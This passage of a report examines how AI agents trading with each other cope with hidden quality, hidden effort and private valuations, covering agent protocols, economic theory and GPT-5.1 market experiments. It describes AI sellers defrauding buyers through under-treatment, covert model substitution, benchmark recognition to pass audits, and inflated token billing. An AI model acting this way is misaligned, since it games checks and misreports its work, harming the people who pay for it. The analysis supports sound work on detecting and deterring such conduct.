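# Governance institutions for AI agents that trade with one another under information asymmetry

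## How AI agents trade and what each side cannot see

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task with little supervision. Most agents today run on large language models, and they can compare products on the web, book a flight or write and test code. In agent-to-agent trade, one agent buys from another, and each acts for a different person or firm. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published common formats for how agents find each other, describe jobs and make payments.

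When AI agents trade, as when people do, one side often knows something that the other cannot find out, such as whether a used car has a bad gearbox or how carefully a surveyor inspected a roof. Economists call this information asymmetry. Human markets more or less cope with it through guarantees, ratings, licences, insurance and courts, but people designed nearly all of these for other people. It is an open question whether they can serve the same purpose when both traders are software.

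### Who takes part

Suppose a small company has received a forty-page supply contract and wants a summary before it signs. Its AI purchasing agent, the buyer agent, tries to buy one from the seller agent, which acts for a firm that sells document work. The company and the firm are principals, the people or organisations for whom AI agents act. Nobody at either business watches the exchange.

Other parties are involved besides these four. Each agent runs on a model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and both agents may well use the same model. A platform may list the sellers and carry the messages. A payment network moves the money, either a card network such as Visa or a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which is one running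 copy with its own user, history, memory and tools, because two instances of the same model can behave differently. So when a summary turns out badly, the fault may lie in the developer's model, the seller's setup or only that one run.

### One purchase from start to finish

The buyer agent first has to find a seller. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. Under A2A, every seller agent writes and publishes its own agent card, a short file at a fixed web address that gives its operator, its skills and how to reach it. Ghumare (2026) remarks in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, that the examples in the skills field are closer to product copy than to documentation.

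A buyer who wants more than the seller's word can look for a record of the seller. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives each agent an identifier and attaches customers' ratings and independent checks to it. They proposed it because A2A assumes the two agents already trust each other. Ethereum's fuller text of *ERC-8004* lets a customer leave a score from 0 to 100 that anyone can read.

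The offer and the agreement come next. The buyer agent sends the contract and asks for a price, the two agents may haggle, and the seller agent opens a task, which is A2A's unit of work. The seller also needs to know that the company behind the buyer agent authorised the purchase. Payment systems have so far assumed that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted site, as the documentation for the payment standard AP2 points out. AP2 replaces the click with a mandate, a cryptographically signed authorisation. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the list of items and prices, and the buyer's side signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. If no human will be present, the user signs limits in advance (for example, only contract summaries, at most 8 each), and the agent then signs the particular order with its own key. The specification treats the agent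 itself as a possible attacker, so it requires ordinary deterministic code to check the mandates.

To handle payment, the agents might use x402, a standard that lets a web server quote a price in reply to a request and collect the money in the same exchange. It began at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Linux Foundation (2026) now houses it, with 40 member organisations that include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Google. It supports cards as well as stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of a currency. Coinbase's *How it works* describes a flow in which the server checks the buyer's signed payment, does the work, settles the payment and only then returns the result, so the buyer pays before seeing any of the summary. A service called a facilitator may verify and submit the payment, but it does not hold the funds, as Cloudflare notes, so no intermediary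 has money to return to a dissatisfied buyer.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for jobs paid through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until agreed conditions are met. Here the third party is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays out by fixed rules. The client locks up the price, and the provider submits a reference to the finished work. An evaluator, whom the client names at the outset, then either releases the money or sends it back. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can have a refund. The client may also name itself as evaluator, which puts the provider at risk because a company could read a good summary, reject it and get its money back.

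Delivery under A2A consists of an artifact (here the summary) and a change in the task's state to "completed", which the seller's own server reports. This state shows that the seller agent has finished but doesn't indicate how well it did the work.

Suppose the company discovers months later that a renewal clause missing from the summary binds it for three more years. When it complains, someone has to act as verifier, the party that decides whether the seller did the promised work. Under AP2, a card network can compare the mandate the user signed with the transaction details, which settles whether the company ordered this summary at this price. The specification does not cover the procedure for resolving disputes. ERC-8183 has no arbitration, and a rejection or an expired deadline is final. Together, the protocols deal thoroughly with who authorised what, but they offer much less help in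 deciding whether the work was any good, which is the subject of the company's complaint.

### Hidden quality, hidden effort and private valuation

The company's trouble could have come about in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ.

The seller's software may lose track of clauses in any contract over thirty pages. The seller would know this from its own tests before the order came in, but the buyer could not see it. This is hidden quality, a fact about the seller or its service that exists before the deal and that the buyer cannot observe. It causes adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract worse sellers and drive off better ones.

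Or perhaps the software is excellent, but after taking the order the seller agent ran a cheaper model, or read only the first ten pages and guessed at the rest. This is hidden effort, a choice one party makes after the deal that the other cannot observe, and the problem it causes is called moral hazard. A trial job before the purchase would probably expose weak software, but it would not stop a seller from working carefully on trial jobs and carelessly on paid ones.

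Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, but that designers could in principle build agents with no urge to shirk. That might remove much of the problem of shirking inside a single firm. It does not remove it between two firms, because the seller's principal pays for the computing and keeps whatever the agent saves. Even an agent with no aversion to work may therefore run a job once through a small model when the buyer expected three passes through a large one.

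A private valuation is the highest price a buyer would pay, or the lowest a seller would accept, known only to that side. It can prevent a trade even when nobody is deceived about the work. Suppose the company would pay up to 10 and the seller would accept as little as 4. Any price in between leaves both better off, but each has a reason to claim a tighter limit than it has, and if both agents exaggerate enough, they will fail to agree. The loss here is the missed trade, whereas hidden quality and hidden effort also leave buyers with bad work they have paid for.

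A company buys a contract summary to avoid reading the contract, but it would have to read the contract to check the summary properly. The summary is a credence service, meaning that the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after receiving it. Much of what agents are likely to sell one another, such as research, code review and advice, seems to be at least partly of this kind.

### The contract summary in numbers

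In a simple example, a summary sells for 6. A careful summary is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4 to produce, while a careless one is worth 0 and costs 1.

| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 10 | 0 |
| Cost to the seller | 4 | 1 |
| Seller's profit at a price of 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Buyer's gain at a price of 6 | 4 | −6 |
| Both sides together | 6 | −1 |

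The seller makes a profit of 2 if it does the job honestly and 5 if it cheats. A seller that considers only this deal, and whose work nobody can check, earns 3 more by doing the job badly. A buyer agent that can work this out will not order, so the 6 in value that an honest deal would have created is lost. A market can empty this way even though every honest trade in it would be profitable. Unless something reduces the average profit from careless work by at least 3, the seller does better by cheating.

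### What changes when the traders are software

All of this would hold for two human traders as well. Software changes several of the conditions, some for the better.

Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing. The owner of a seller agent can run a hundred copies under a hundred names. These are Sybil identities, apparently separate participants that one party controls, and Chan and colleagues warn that anonymity makes Sybil attacks possible. The owner can also drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called an identity reset, whereas a human reviewer who does bad work has only one name and one career to lose. Copying can also make testing more useful, because if two agents are the same program with the same set-up, a test of one is informative about the other. The same can't be assumed of two lawyers in the same office.

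A seller can swap the model behind its name without telling anyone. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents that work together without access to each other's internal state. Under ERC-8004, the owner of an identifier can sell it or rewrite the file that describes the agent while the old scores stay attached, so excellent ratings may describe a program that no longer runs. According to Ethereum's text, the standard also cannot guarantee that the capabilities an agent advertises work.

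The speed of AI agents also makes cheating harder to stop. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often cannot oversee them in real time and have to put safeguards in place beforehand. In the contract summary example, a careless seller that fills 1,000 orders before the first complaint arrives has made 5,000, where honest work would have brought 2,000. A sanction that begins with the first complaint comes too late to prevent that extra gain of 3,000.

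Software also leaves better records than people do. A2A tasks carry a history, AP2 produces signed receipts, and nobody can delete an entry on a blockchain. A verifier can often reconstruct exactly what two agents exchanged, which is rarely possible in a dispute over a telephone order. But the records mostly don't cover the seller's internal work, where the seller chooses whether to be careful or careless.

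In theory agents could go further and read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh discuss a result by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In his version, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Neither player can gain by changing its program, because any change would make the other program cheat, so the two cooperate even in a single round. This works for short programs, but it helps much less with agents built on language models, because these models have hundreds of billions of parameters and nobody can yet tell from the parameters how a model will behave. Providers also add instructions, called system prompts, that outsiders generally can't see.

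Many trading agents run on the same few models. A cautious buyer might compare summaries from three sellers. If each seller independently misses a given clause one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three run on the same model and share its blind spot, the chance that they all miss it is close to one in ten, and their agreement is little evidence that the summaries are complete. This is correlated failure, in which many agents fail together because they share a model, a tool or a weakness. Hadfield and Koh expect it to spread as firms copy the same agents. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Those were simple trading algorithms, so the case shows how fast such failures can spread but little about how often language models will make the same mistake.

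### What an institution is

An institution here means a set of rules and the third parties that apply them, which together change what traders know or the consequences of cheating. Hadfield and Koh point out that even a voluntary sale presupposes property, contract and agency law. They add that before the regulatory state existed, merchants managed much of their trade privately by keeping records of past conduct and forming clubs that could exclude people.

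Developers should try to train agents to be honest, and it would help, but training is not enough on its own. Chan and colleagues compare it to driving lessons, which do not replace traffic lights and speed cameras. In trade, buyers also cannot see whether a seller's agent had the training, so the agent's honesty is one more quality hidden from them.

The institutions that might close the gap of 3 are these:

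- disclosure, which gives the other side facts it could not otherwise see, ideally in a form it can check;
- reputation, which makes today's careless job cost tomorrow's orders;
- persistent identity, without which a bad reputation costs only the price of a new name;
- deposits, escrow and warranties, which put money at risk before the work starts;
- intermediaries, third parties that match, screen, certify or act for the two sides;
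- private judges and self-executing contracts, which decide complaints and move the money without a court;
- courts and the law of liability, which settle whose principal answers for what an agent agreed;
- insurance, where a company that has to pay for failures gains a reason to inspect the agents it covers;
- public rules, which can impose any of the above on traders who would not choose it.

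## Hidden quality and hidden effort

A buyer who orders a summary may get a careless one because the seller's software is weak (hidden quality) or because the seller skimps after taking the order (hidden effort). Economists analyzed both problems in the 1970s, and most of their findings apply to AI agents, with one large complication.

### Why careful sellers leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained hidden quality with the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. The same argument applies to a market for contract summaries in which each seller has one piece of software that produces either only careful summaries (worth 10, cost 4) or only careless ones (worth 0, cost 1). Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers know only that a share q of the sellers is careful.

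A summary from a random seller is worth 10q on average, so buyers will pay at most 10q. Careful sellers need at least 4. If q is 0.7, the price can go as high as 7 and careful sellers do well. If q is 0.3, the price cannot exceed 3, so careful sellers leave. Buyers then work out that only careless sellers remain and stop paying. The market survives only if q is at least 0.4.

When q is 0.3, trade would still be worthwhile overall, because the average summary would be worth 3 and cost 1.9. Trade fails because no single price suits both buyers and careful sellers. Akerlof counts this lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what buyers lose to cheats.

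With many grades of quality, the market can collapse completely. In Akerlof's example, the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 to their owners on average, so they are worth 0.75 to buyers, who won't pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off.

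The lemons argument assumes that sellers know their own quality, which may not hold for AI agents. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that language models judge their own competence poorly, so an agent may advertise a skill in good faith and be wrong. A firm that never tested its agent knows little more than the buyer does. Akerlof shows that when both sides share the same estimate of quality, trade still goes on at a price that reflects the average. Adverse selection becomes a problem once the seller runs its own tests and keeps the results to itself.

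Another premise is that buyers know q. In a new market probably nobody does, and if buyers underestimate q, a market that would have worked can fail.

The premise that buyers cannot tell sellers apart before they pay looks weakest. Unlike a patient choosing a surgeon, a buyer agent can send a seller agent fifty trial jobs in an afternoon.

### Trial tasks and signals

A trial task is a job whose right answer the buyer already knows. Economists call this screening, because the side that lacks the information sets the test. Suppose careful software passes a given trial 95% of the time and careless software 20% of the time. In the failed market, where q was 0.3, a seller that passes one trial has about a 0.67 probability of being careful. A buyer would now pay it up to 6.7, more than the 4 a careful seller needs. After two passes, the probability that the seller is careful rises to about 0.91.

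Trials have to resemble the real work, because scores on standard benchmarks often correlate only weakly with performance on actual jobs (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025, *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*).

A careful seller can also move first and offer proof. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when such a signal is believable. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers cannot tell which is which. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it adds nothing to anyone's output. Employers assume that people with at least a certain amount of education produce 2 and everyone else produces 1, and they pay accordingly. If the threshold lies between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching, so the employers' assumption is correct. If education cost both groups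 the same, both would make the same choice, and employers could not use education to tell them apart.

The signal can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose a quarter of the workers are less productive. With no education, everyone earns the average, 1.75. With an education threshold just above 1 unit, the more productive workers keep slightly less than 1.5 after paying for their education, and the others earn 1.

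For summaries, the signal might be a certificate from a demanding evaluation. At a price of 6, a careful seller makes 2 per order, and a careless seller that is mistaken for a careful one makes 5. Say the certificate costs a careful seller 100 and a careless one 1,000, because the careless one fails many times before it passes. The careful seller recovers its cost after 50 orders and the careless one after 200, so the certificate separates them only if it expires between the 50th and the 200th order. Certificates for people usually last for years, but for an agent that can fill 1,000 orders before anyone complains, limiting the number of orders makes more sense than limiting the number of days.

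Mittal's June 2026 paper applies these ideas to the skills that agents advertise. An A2A agent card either lists a skill or does not, and listing one is free. Mittal proves that such listings cannot separate good sellers from bad ones, because every seller would copy any wording that earned more trust. Reliability then brings no reward, so no seller invests in it.

The remedy Mittal proposes is a layer of evidence above the existing protocols. Instead of a bare skill, a card would give a success rate, the test behind it, the version of the software and an expiry date. Buyers would add trial tasks, independent evaluators would sign their results, and a shared record would keep track of outcomes. Write g for what a seller gains by having buyers think it reliable. Mittal shows that good and bad sellers separate exactly when honest proof costs a good seller no more than g and faking it costs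 a bad seller more than g. (In the summary example the bad seller gains more than the good one, since it also saves on production, so the test has to be harsher.)

A small simulation accompanies the proofs, with sellers that are right either 55% or 92% of the time. Cheating collapses at the point the formula predicts. Mittal says that the simulation used no language model and that its numbers are assumed, so it illustrates the proofs but is not evidence about real markets.

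### Swapping the model after the test

The arguments in both Spence and Mittal depend on the assumption that faking costs more than honest proof. Unlike a used car, a seller agent can change between the trial and the sale. A careless seller could rent a strong model for the trial, at a cost of 4 instead of 1, and go back to the weak one for paid work. Passing the trial this way costs it an extra 3, which it recovers on the first careless order.

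Mittal proposes that a change of version should cancel the old evidence. This covers announced updates but not those a seller conceals. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A buyer who sees only outputs has difficulty detecting this. The provider can substitute on only some requests, chosen at random, or recognise a benchmark and use the advertised model while it runs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) concludes that test requests must look like ordinary ones, or a dishonest provider will route them to the advertised model.

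Detection has become much cheaper since then. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a service's answers with what the promised model would be likely to write. Its test can detect a provider that swaps the model on only 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. The test kept false alarms within its limit at all 26 ordinary honest services tested.

This helps anyone buying access to a named model more than it helps a buyer of contract summaries. The seller of a summary has usually not promised a particular model, so the buyer has nothing to compare the answers with. A company with one contract to summarise also does not send a few hundred requests, though a platform that pools many buyers might. Secure enclaves, hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it ran, would settle this more directly, but only where sellers agree to use them.

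Easy testing weakens Akerlof's argument as applied to AI agents, but only if the tested program is the one that does the work. If a seller can pick a different program for each order, it can choose poor quality after the sale, and the problem becomes hidden effort.

### Paying for effort nobody sees

A contract cannot directly reward an action that nobody can observe, but it can reward something the action influences. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a gold mine where hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker idles and the owner expects a profit of 1,000. A bonus of 100, paid only for a rich find, makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit to about 1,433. They apply this reasoning to teams of AI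 agents in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks but cannot see what the others read or how they reasoned.

Paying for results exposes the worker to luck. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run on average. The owner sees only when it breaks down. Pay based on running time gives the repairman a reason to work, but he can lose money through no fault of his own, and if he dislikes risk he will want compensation for that. The best contract balances the incentive to work against this risk. In Holmstrom's worked example, it brings out half the effort that would be best if the owner could watch. Holmstrom also proves that any further information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

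Trial tasks hidden among ordinary orders provide information of this kind. Suppose one order in twenty is a secret trial, with the pass rates used above (95% for careful work and 20% for careless), and the seller pays a penalty for each failed trial. A careless job then leads to a penalty 4% of the time and a careful one 0.25% of the time. For this difference to outweigh the extra profit of 3 from careless work, the penalty has to be 80, or about thirteen times the price of a summary. Careful sellers would lose an average of 0.2 per order to penalties. If half of all orders were trials, a penalty of 8 would be enough, but the buyer would spend half its money on summaries it already had. How to impose a penalty as large as 80, whether through lost future business or a deposit, is a separate problem.

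Holmstrom's result depends on the worker's dislike of risk, and a firm that sells thousands of summaries should mind an occasional unlucky failure much less than a repairman would. The exception is when failures are correlated, because a flaw in the underlying model could make the firm fail hundreds of trials in the same week and incur all the penalties at once.

Sellers of AI work often charge for computation instead of results, which also tempts them to run more computation than the job needs or to overstate how much they ran. Suppose a seller charges one and a half times its computing cost. A careful summary costs 4 to produce and sells for 6, so the seller earns 2. If the seller runs needless extra passes until the cost reaches 8, it charges 12 and earns 4. If it spends 1 but claims to have spent 4, it charges 6 and earns 5.

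Providers usually bill by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, but the provider reports that the word was split into four and charges double. The user sees one word either way. A follow-up, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), develops a statistical test that accumulates evidence of such misreporting over many requests. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such audits mostly check the provider's own reports against each other, so honest billing requires evidence the provider does not control.

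Accurate token counts are not enough either. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes how a provider can steer the model into writing longer answers and then bill truthfully for every token. Charging only for the visible answer lets buyers exploit the provider instead. Many models reason at length in text that the buyer never sees, and a buyer can send requests that trigger a lot of this reasoning but produce a short reply. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no price based on visible output alone can both be fair to honest users and limit the provider's losses from such requests.

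A fixed price gives the seller a reason to do too little work, while a metered price gives it a reason to do too much or to report work it didn't do.

### Credence services

Car repairs and medical treatment are credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines these as goods whose buyers can tell afterwards how well off the purchase has left them, but not whether they received the kind they needed. A mechanic can replace too little, so that the car still doesn't run (under-treatment), replace more than necessary (over-treatment), or charge for a filter he never changed (overcharging). A seller agent under-treats when it runs a small model on a difficult contract, over-treats when it makes five passes over a one-page letter, and overcharges when it bills for a large model after using a small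 one.

Other economists apply the term to qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. The contract summary is closer to that harder case.

A larger share of honest experts in such markets can leave customers worse off, according to the model in *Doing Less for More* (2025). Customers become more willing to accept a recommendation, which gives the other experts more reason to cheat.

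### Six hundred markets of AI agents

Most of the argument so far is theory about traders who calculate well. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested how language models behave. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers in a market design that Dulleck and colleagues had used with people.

Each market has four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem is equally likely to be large or small, and the buyer does not know which. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. The buyer gets a value of 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays the seller either way. Sellers post a price for each treatment. Buyers see the prices and either choose a seller or stay out and earn 1.6. The seller learns the size of the buyer's problem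 for free before treating it.

Erlei and Meub ran this under three sets of rules. With no rule, sellers can give either treatment and charge either price. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment it got, so the seller must charge the matching price. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but can still overcharge. They also varied one line of the sellers' instructions, which told sellers to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller. A fourth version gave no objective. They ran each of the twelve combinations 50 times, for a total of 600 one-shot markets. The table gives the average prices for the cheap and the thorough treatment, and how many buyers ordered.

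| Sellers' stated goal | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, none | 5 and 9, none | 8 and 8, all |
| None given | 5 and 8, none | 4 and 7, all | 8 and 8, all |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, none | 6 and 8, none | 6 and 8, all |
| Joint payoff | 2 and 6, nearly all | 2 and 3, all | 2 and 6, all |

With no rule, standard theory predicts that sellers will give everyone the cheap treatment while charging for the thorough one, and that competition will push that price down to 3. Buyers would still gain a little at that price, because half of problems are small and the cheap treatment fixes them. The GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal or a selfish one did intend this fraud, but they asked for 7 or 8, so buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. Sellers told to be fair were mostly honest, and a buyer would have gained 4 on average by trading with them, compared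 with 1.6 for staying out, but none did. The buyers could not see the sellers' instructions, so this is the loss Akerlof described, in which worthwhile trades don't happen because buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones.

Verifiability should have helped, because buyers can then predict from the prices which treatment the seller will choose. A seller that charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one makes a profit of 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so it will always choose the cheap one, and a buyer can expect to gain only 1 from the deal. All the buyers accepted these prices. Every buyer refused prices of 5 and 9, which give the same profit on both treatments and so remove the reason to cheat, though these sellers mostly planned to cheat anyway. The buyers seem to have considered how low the prices were and not what those prices would lead the seller to do.

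Liability brought every buyer into the market regardless of the sellers' goal, but it did little to lower prices. At a price of 8 for either treatment, a buyer keeps 2, barely more than it gets by staying out.

### Sixteen rounds, and a comparison with people

Erlei and Meub ran a second set of simulations, 15 per condition, in which the same eight agents met for 16 rounds. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem. In half of the markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, but each buyer knew only its own dealings with them.

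Prices fell over the first few rounds and most buyers began to order, but fraud did not fall. The table compares the markets with no rule and no recognisable sellers with the results of Dulleck and colleagues, whose whole experiment had 936 human participants.

| | People | No goal given | Own payoff | Fairness | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who order | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
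| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 3.95 | 4.37 | 3.43 |
| Large problems under-treated | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Seller's profit per round | 2.36 | 2.04 | 1.31 | −0.01 | −0.82 |

Human sellers cheat often but not always, while AI sellers cheat nearly always or almost never, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Among people, under-treatment fell from 73% to 53% with verifiability, and to 36% when buyers could also recognise sellers. Among GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal, it stayed at 87% or more in every condition. AI buyers also tend to choose the cheapest seller, which ends up with most of the trade.

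Reputation produced the most puzzling result. When sellers had no stated goal, total income over the 16 rounds was higher if buyers could recognise them than if they could not, at 322 against 234. When sellers were self-interested, total income was lower if buyers could recognise them, at about 9.75 per round against 15. Erlei and Meub conclude that the effect of reputation among AI agents is ambiguous and hard to predict.

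When sellers were self-interested, buyers most likely did better without reputation because those markets happened to draw more small problems. These sellers gave every large problem the cheap treatment, whether or not buyers could recognise the seller, so they solved a buyer's problem only if it was small. The average prices buyers paid and the average income they earned imply that sellers solved about 69% of problems without reputation and 48% with it. The sellers' conduct cannot explain this difference because it was the same in both cases, and buyers did not know the size of their problem when they ordered. For sellers with no stated goal, the implied shares are 63% without reputation and 77% with it, and the change in the sellers' behaviour accounts for only about half of that difference.

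If half the problems had been small throughout, the same behavior would have produced income of roughly 12.7 per round with reputation and 10.7 without it for sellers with no goal, and 10.8 and 10.1 for self-interested sellers. This correction is rough, since buyers probably reacted to their luck, but it turns a reversal into a modest gain in both cases. The finding that verifiability lowers total income for sellers with no goal has the same weakness, because the implied share of solved problems drops from 63% to 40% while the sellers under-treat just as much. The figures on prices and fraud are much more reliable than those on income.

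### How far the experiment carries

The code in these markets enforces liability by making under-treatment impossible, so buyers don't have to notice or prove a failure, and there is no judge who could rule wrongly. The result shows that trade revives if enforcement is perfect, but it leaves open whether anybody can enforce a promise about a contract summary. In experiments with human participants, Dulleck and colleagues also found that liability mattered most, but they had built in the same guarantee.

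The buyers in the experiment also had an easier task than real buyers would. They learned their payoff after each round of the repeated markets, so they could tell when a seller had left their problem unsolved, yet they kept ordering. A company that receives a bad summary may not find out that it is bad, so buyer agents of this type are unlikely to discipline sellers of credence services on their own.

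Every trader was a copy of the same model, which may explain why fraud rates were so close to 0 or 100%. A market with several models, or with buyer agents trained to work out a seller's incentives, could behave quite differently, so the exact percentages are not a reliable forecast.

The sellers' stated goals had the largest effect in the study, but a seller's principal writes the prompt and so decides whether to ask for fairness. With no rule, a firm would have little reason to do so, because fair sellers roughly broke even while self-interested ones made 1.31 per round. Under verifiability without reputation, fair sellers made the most, at 0.85, compared with 0.69 for those with no stated goal and 0.54 for self-interested ones. Erlei and Meub see promise in this result, since it would give firms a commercial reason to choose honest agents. However, all four sellers in each market had the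 same goal, so the study did not test whether an individual firm could earn more than 0.85 by using a selfish seller against three fair ones.

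## Bargaining and disclosure with private information

Even if a buyer could be certain that every summary on offer was carefully written, some worthwhile deals would still fail because each agent has a reason to misstate its private valuation. Better bargaining rules can reduce this loss, but a 1983 theorem shows that they cannot eliminate it.

### Why some good deals fail

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range. The two ranges overlap, and every value within them is possible. Both sides care only about expected profit, and either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure produces a sale every time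 the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This result covers haggling, sealed bids and even protocols not yet invented, because every procedure has an equivalent in which both sides report their valuations to a coordinator and have no reason to lie.

The theorem holds because getting both agents to report honestly costs money. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. One way to make both agents honest is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither can improve its price by lying. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so a third party has to supply the remaining 0.2.

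The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why no cheaper method exists. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could claim that its value was v and keep the difference whenever it traded. To prevent this, the buyer's expected profit has to rise with its value at the rate v, which makes it v²/2, or 1/6 on average. The average gain from trade for the two sides together is also 1/6, so the buyer has to receive the entire gain, and by the same argument so does the seller. The two sides must therefore receive 1/3 in total, but trade generates only 1/6, so the smallest workable subsidy is the remaining 1/6.

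Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example trades only when value exceeds cost by at least 1/4. In one simple game that achieves this, both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. With a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, the buyer offers 0.68, the seller asks 0.45 and they trade at about 0.57. With a value of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, the buyer offers 0.48, the seller asks 0.52 and they don't trade, even though the value exceeds the cost.

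In this game, seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades don't take place, but these are the trades with the smallest gains. A gap of x between value and cost has density 1 − x, so the expected gains are the integral of x(1 − x) from 1/4 to 1, which is 27/192. If all worthwhile trades took place, the integral would start at 0 and equal 32/192. The best procedure therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

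Simpler rules do almost as well. At a fixed price of 0.5, which either side can refuse, the agents capture 75% of the gains and have no reason to misstate their values. They also capture 75% if a coin toss decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a rule that *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) analyses for less tractable distributions. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves that a fixed price loses at most half the gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, show that the best procedure captures at least half the gains for any distributions. A price list is probably good enough for something as cheap as a contract summary.

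### Premises an institution could change

Someone could pay the subsidy, but a third party that controls the trade is more likely to want a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-seeking broker in the uniform example would allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, which loses half the possible gains from trade.

According to the textbook chapter, the loss per trader also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A buyer agent can easily ask a hundred sellers for quotes, so the loss should be small for standard services. The problem remains for specialised services, for instance when only one seller has the data the buyer needs.

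The two sides could also commit earlier. The theorem assumes that each side can withdraw after learning its own valuation. Earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had found procedures that are fully efficient, need no subsidy and lead traders to report their valuations honestly, but some traders expect to lose by taking part once they know their valuations. Two firms that trade regularly could agree to such a procedure before either knows what any particular job is worth. They would gain on average, though their agents would sometimes have to go through with a negotiation they would rather skip.

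Finally, the theorem assumes that agents cannot prove their valuations. Principals usually write down their agents' price limits, but showing a limit to the other side does not prove the valuation behind it. A principal that would pay 0.6 has a reason to sign an instruction to pay no more than 0.5 if it expects the seller to see it. The same deals then fail as when the agent misstates the valuation itself.

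### How AI agents bargain

Language models do not calculate perfectly, as the theorem assumes traders do. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model, with a private limit on price. The software kept binding offers separate from conversation.

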